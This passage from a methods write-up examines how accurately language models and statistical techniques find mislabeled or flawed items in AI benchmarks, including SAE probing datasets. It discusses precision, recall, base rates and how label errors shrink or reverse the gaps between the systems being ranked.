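No published study seems to have measured how well models find flawed items in an SAE benchmark. The vote on CoLA comes closest, but there are no expert verdicts to compare it with, so its precision and recall are unknown. Wang and colleagues' audit of 168 benchmarks excluded those that test evaluation methods. The rest of the evidence on detection comes from general benchmarks, whose items are mostly exam questions and programming tasks.

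An auditor's precision is the share of the items it flags that are flawed, and its recall is the share of flawed items that it flags. Agreement between repeated audits is the share of items that get the same verdict twice. An auditor can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Precision depends heavily on how common flaws are. If a share π of items is flawed, and the auditor flags a share r of the flawed items and a share f of the sound ones, then

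$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 5% of 1,000 texts have wrong labels, and a model flags 80% of these but also 10% of the correctly labeled texts. It finds 40 of the 50 mislabeled texts and wrongly flags 95 others, so its precision is 40/135, or about 30%. Deleting every flagged text would remove more than two correctly labeled texts for each mislabeled one. If 25% of the labels were wrong, as the model vote suggests for CoLA, the same model would have a precision of about 73%.

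Now suppose the model audits the same texts again and its mistakes on the two passes are independent. It gives the same verdict on 81% of the texts, but it flags only 31% of the originally flagged texts again. Keeping only the texts it flags both times would raise precision to 77% and lower recall to 64%. If it instead makes the same mistakes on both passes, agreement is perfect and precision stays at 30%.

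### Model judges against trivial baselines

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) tested how well language models detect three kinds of flaw in multiple-choice questions. An item is contaminated if it appears word for word, or nearly so, on the internet. It has a shortcut if models can pick the answer from the choices alone without being able to guess what the question was. It has a writing error if it breaks one of 19 rules from education research, such as the rule that an item must have only one correct answer. The paper compared the models' verdicts with 8,042 human judgments, and tested 23 models on shortcuts and writing errors.

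The table shows the judge with the best agreement for each kind of flaw. The baseline is the more accurate of two trivial strategies, calling every item flawed or calling none flawed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Flaw | Judge | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | GPT-5 with Google search | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
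| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Writing errors in AI benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Writing errors in student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

Only three of the 23 models were significantly more accurate than the trivial baselines at detecting shortcuts, and only four at detecting writing errors in AI benchmarks. On student exams, Gemini was less accurate than a rule that never reports a flaw and therefore never finds one.

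The two rows on writing errors illustrate the base-rate problem. The published accuracy, F1 and share of flawed items imply that Gemini found about 67% of the errors in AI benchmarks and about 60% of those in exams, and that it raised false alarms on about 12% to 13% of the sound cases in both. But 26% of the cases in AI benchmarks had errors, compared with 7% to 8% in exams, so its precision was about 65% on AI benchmarks and 29% on exams.

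Balepur and colleagues selected the AI benchmark items partly based on GPT-5's flags, to get enough flawed and unflawed examples. Precision would probably be below 65% on a random sample with fewer flawed items.

### Finding flaws from patterns of answers

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, searched for flawed questions from models' results alone. If a benchmark measures one ability, a model that gets one question right should be more likely to get another right, so a question whose results correlate weakly or negatively with the rest may be flawed. They ranked the questions of nine benchmarks this way, using the answers of 40 to 91 language models, and had experts check the top 50 in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those 50 were flawed.

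They also had OpenAI's o1 read the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, along with the answer key and some models' responses. They report a precision of 98%, but that figure is more likely the share of all 100 questions that o1 judged correctly. About 30 of the questions were invalid, so even if o1 caught them all, one false alarm would lower precision to 97%.

This result provides almost no evidence about wrong labels, because 93.3% of the invalid questions had grading problems, such as software that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Only about one question was ambiguous, and about one had a wrong answer key. Sparse probing has no equivalent grading problem, since a text classifier only answers yes or no. The closest equivalent in SAEBench would be an error in the program that parses the autointerp scorer's replies.

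Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more detailed model of how answers depend on ability. The probability that a model with ability θ gives the answer in the key is

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of matching the key by guessing is c, and the probability that an extremely strong model matches it is d. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

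Using 114 models, the method flagged 874 of 19,164 items from seven benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong answer key. But the method found about 710 flawed items and missed about 550 (3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items), so its recall was only about 56%.

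GPT-5.4 set the reference labels for these figures by combining the judgments of several strong models. The method flags items where strong models' answers differ from the answer key, and GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as those models, so precision could be lower if humans labeled the items. A much simpler rule, which counts how many of the ten best models' answers differ from the key, reached 91.5% precision on the top 200 items.

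Researchers could apply either method to sparse probing by treating SAEs as the test takers. SAEBench has a large collection of SAEs, but all of them use activations from just two language models. If Gemma-2-2B misinterprets a text, probes on every good SAE trained on that model could misclassify it, making a correct label look wrong. Truong and colleagues recommend using models from at least ten organizations. In Land and Bikel's tests, precision among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% with 114 models to 71% with seven.

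Some statistical signals work less well. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had marked as flawed. The signals detected only two to four of the nine.

### An agent that audits 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues had an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect individual tasks using each benchmark's files. It reported major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks, with rates ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety. A major issue is one that no amount of expertise can overcome, such as missing information or tests that reject correct solutions.

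To measure recall, they used problems that others had already identified and ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares these results with those above. The recall figures for BenchMarker and for Land and Bikel, and the precision for writing errors, are calculated here from the published numbers.

| Audit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues, contamination | 86% | 56% |
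| Balepur and colleagues, writing errors in AI benchmarks | 65% | 67% |
| Balepur and colleagues, writing errors in exams | 29% | 60% |
| Land and Bikel, all flagged items | 81% | 56% |
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2 (21 known issues) | 58% | 67% |
| Wang and colleagues, BixBench (24 known issues) | 50% | 63% |
| Wang and colleagues, ScienceAgentBench (12 known issues) | 41% | 83% |

The last three precision figures are probably too low, because the agent also found real problems that weren't on the lists. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 of its major findings by hand, 73% were fully correct and another 18% were partly correct. If 73% of its major findings were correct across all 168 benchmarks, about 19% of tasks would have a real major issue. However, the reviewed findings came from only 12 well-known benchmarks.

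Recall in the table ranges from 56% to 83%, so an item may be flawed even if a model found nothing wrong with it. Stronger models have come out since Claude Opus 4.7 was released in April 2026, and they may well do better.

### Agreement between audits

Wang and colleagues audited some benchmarks twice, once using only the task files and once also using records of AI agents attempting the tasks. On average, the audit without records flagged 53% of the tasks in which the audit with records found a major issue. Some of the difference arises because certain problems appear only when an agent runs the task. The comparison doesn't measure how often the same audit would reach the same verdicts if repeated.

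Some models also apply the same instructions much more strictly than others. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked 300 solutions to science problems for illegitimate shortcuts. GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 25.8%. All three flagged the same 22.0%, which is most of Claude's flags but fewer than half of GPT-5.2's. These models checked solutions rather than test items, but models checking the labels of test items could differ in the same way.

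A more recent audit had much better results. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (November 2026) used language models to check the tasks of a cybersecurity benchmark in two rounds, which agreed on 1,400 tasks and disagreed on 107. Human reviewers then checked 90 of the 1,400 without seeing the models' verdicts. Two of the 50 tasks that the models had flagged were false alarms, and the reviewers found no problems in the 40 unflagged tasks. With only 40 checks, up to about 7.5% of the unflagged tasks could still have problems.

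These figures leave out the 107 disputed tasks, which were probably the hardest to judge. The reviewers could also point to specific files and code changes as evidence. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a review is positive is more a matter of opinion, so models may do less well at checking the labels in probing data.

An auditor's precision can also depend on which cases people check. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes an automatic scorer whose precision in one condition was 0.667 on 81 difficult cases and 0.958 on a representative sample. The scorer agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time overall, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 0.026 to 0.333 across conditions. An auditor with errors this uneven might delete many sound texts from one probing dataset and few from another, which could favor SAEs that do well on the second.

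### How label errors change the scores

Random label errors shrink the gaps between SAEs. If a share e of yes-or-no test labels is wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy a gets a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a(1-2e) + e$$

so the gap between two SAEs is 1 − 2e times its true size. These are the results for two SAEs with true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80:

| Wrong labels | Better SAE | Worse SAE | Gap |
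|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 5% | 0.860 | 0.770 | 0.090 |
| 13% | 0.796 | 0.722 | 0.074 |
| 25% | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.050 |

When some labels are wrong, the better SAE still scores higher on average, but the worse one is more likely to beat it by chance. Suppose two SAEs are tested on the same 1,000 texts, and 60 texts are classified correctly only by the better SAE and 30 only by the worse one. The gap is 30 texts, and sampling new texts would change it by about 9.5 (the square root of 90), so the worse SAE would score higher less than 0.1% of the time. If 25% of labels are wrong, the expected gap falls to 15 texts while the sampling noise stays the same, and the worse SAE scores higher about 6% of the time.

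Wrong labels in the training texts cause further damage because they can change which latents the classifier uses. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping up to half of the training labels while keeping the test labels clean. Classifiers using SAE latents were no more robust to the noise than ordinary logistic regression.

Label errors that follow a pattern can reverse a ranking even with unlimited data. CoLA seems to be an example. Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression on the activations, a probe with 128 latents, and the single latent for ungrammatical text. Judged by the model vote, all three were about equally accurate. On the disputed sentences, where the vote and the published label differ, the single latent matched the vote most often and logistic regression least often. The single latent must therefore do worse than the others on the undisputed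 sentences, and under the published labels its correct answers on the disputed ones also become mistakes. With a quarter of the sentences in dispute, a lead of 20 percentage points on them becomes a deficit of 10 points across the whole dataset under the published labels.

A flawed dataset matters more when a benchmark has fewer datasets. A distortion of 0.10 in one of the 113 datasets of sae-probes changes the average by 0.0009, about as much as a new seed does. The default version of sparse probing has five datasets, and a distortion of 0.10 in all seven or so tasks from one of them would change the average by 0.02, which is more than the smallest reliable difference in Chanin's repeat runs with five latents (0.012). SCR and TPP use two datasets each, so a flaw in one could affect half of the score.

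Flawed items can change rankings of language models too. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised, although only about 5% of the questions were invalid. Most strong models get nearly every GSM8K question right, so a few bad questions can change the order. When Balepur and colleagues dropped questions with two or more writing errors, the ranks of ten models shifted by up to two places, more than when they dropped random questions. Dropping contaminated questions or those with shortcuts left the order unchanged.

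Among the models whose rank changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. It was also the best judge of writing errors overall, so it probably flagged some of the questions. A model may flag questions that confuse it, which it also tends to get wrong, so removing them would raise its score.

Rewriting flawed items with a model is also risky. Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a Qwen model correct the writing errors in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions contained a new error.
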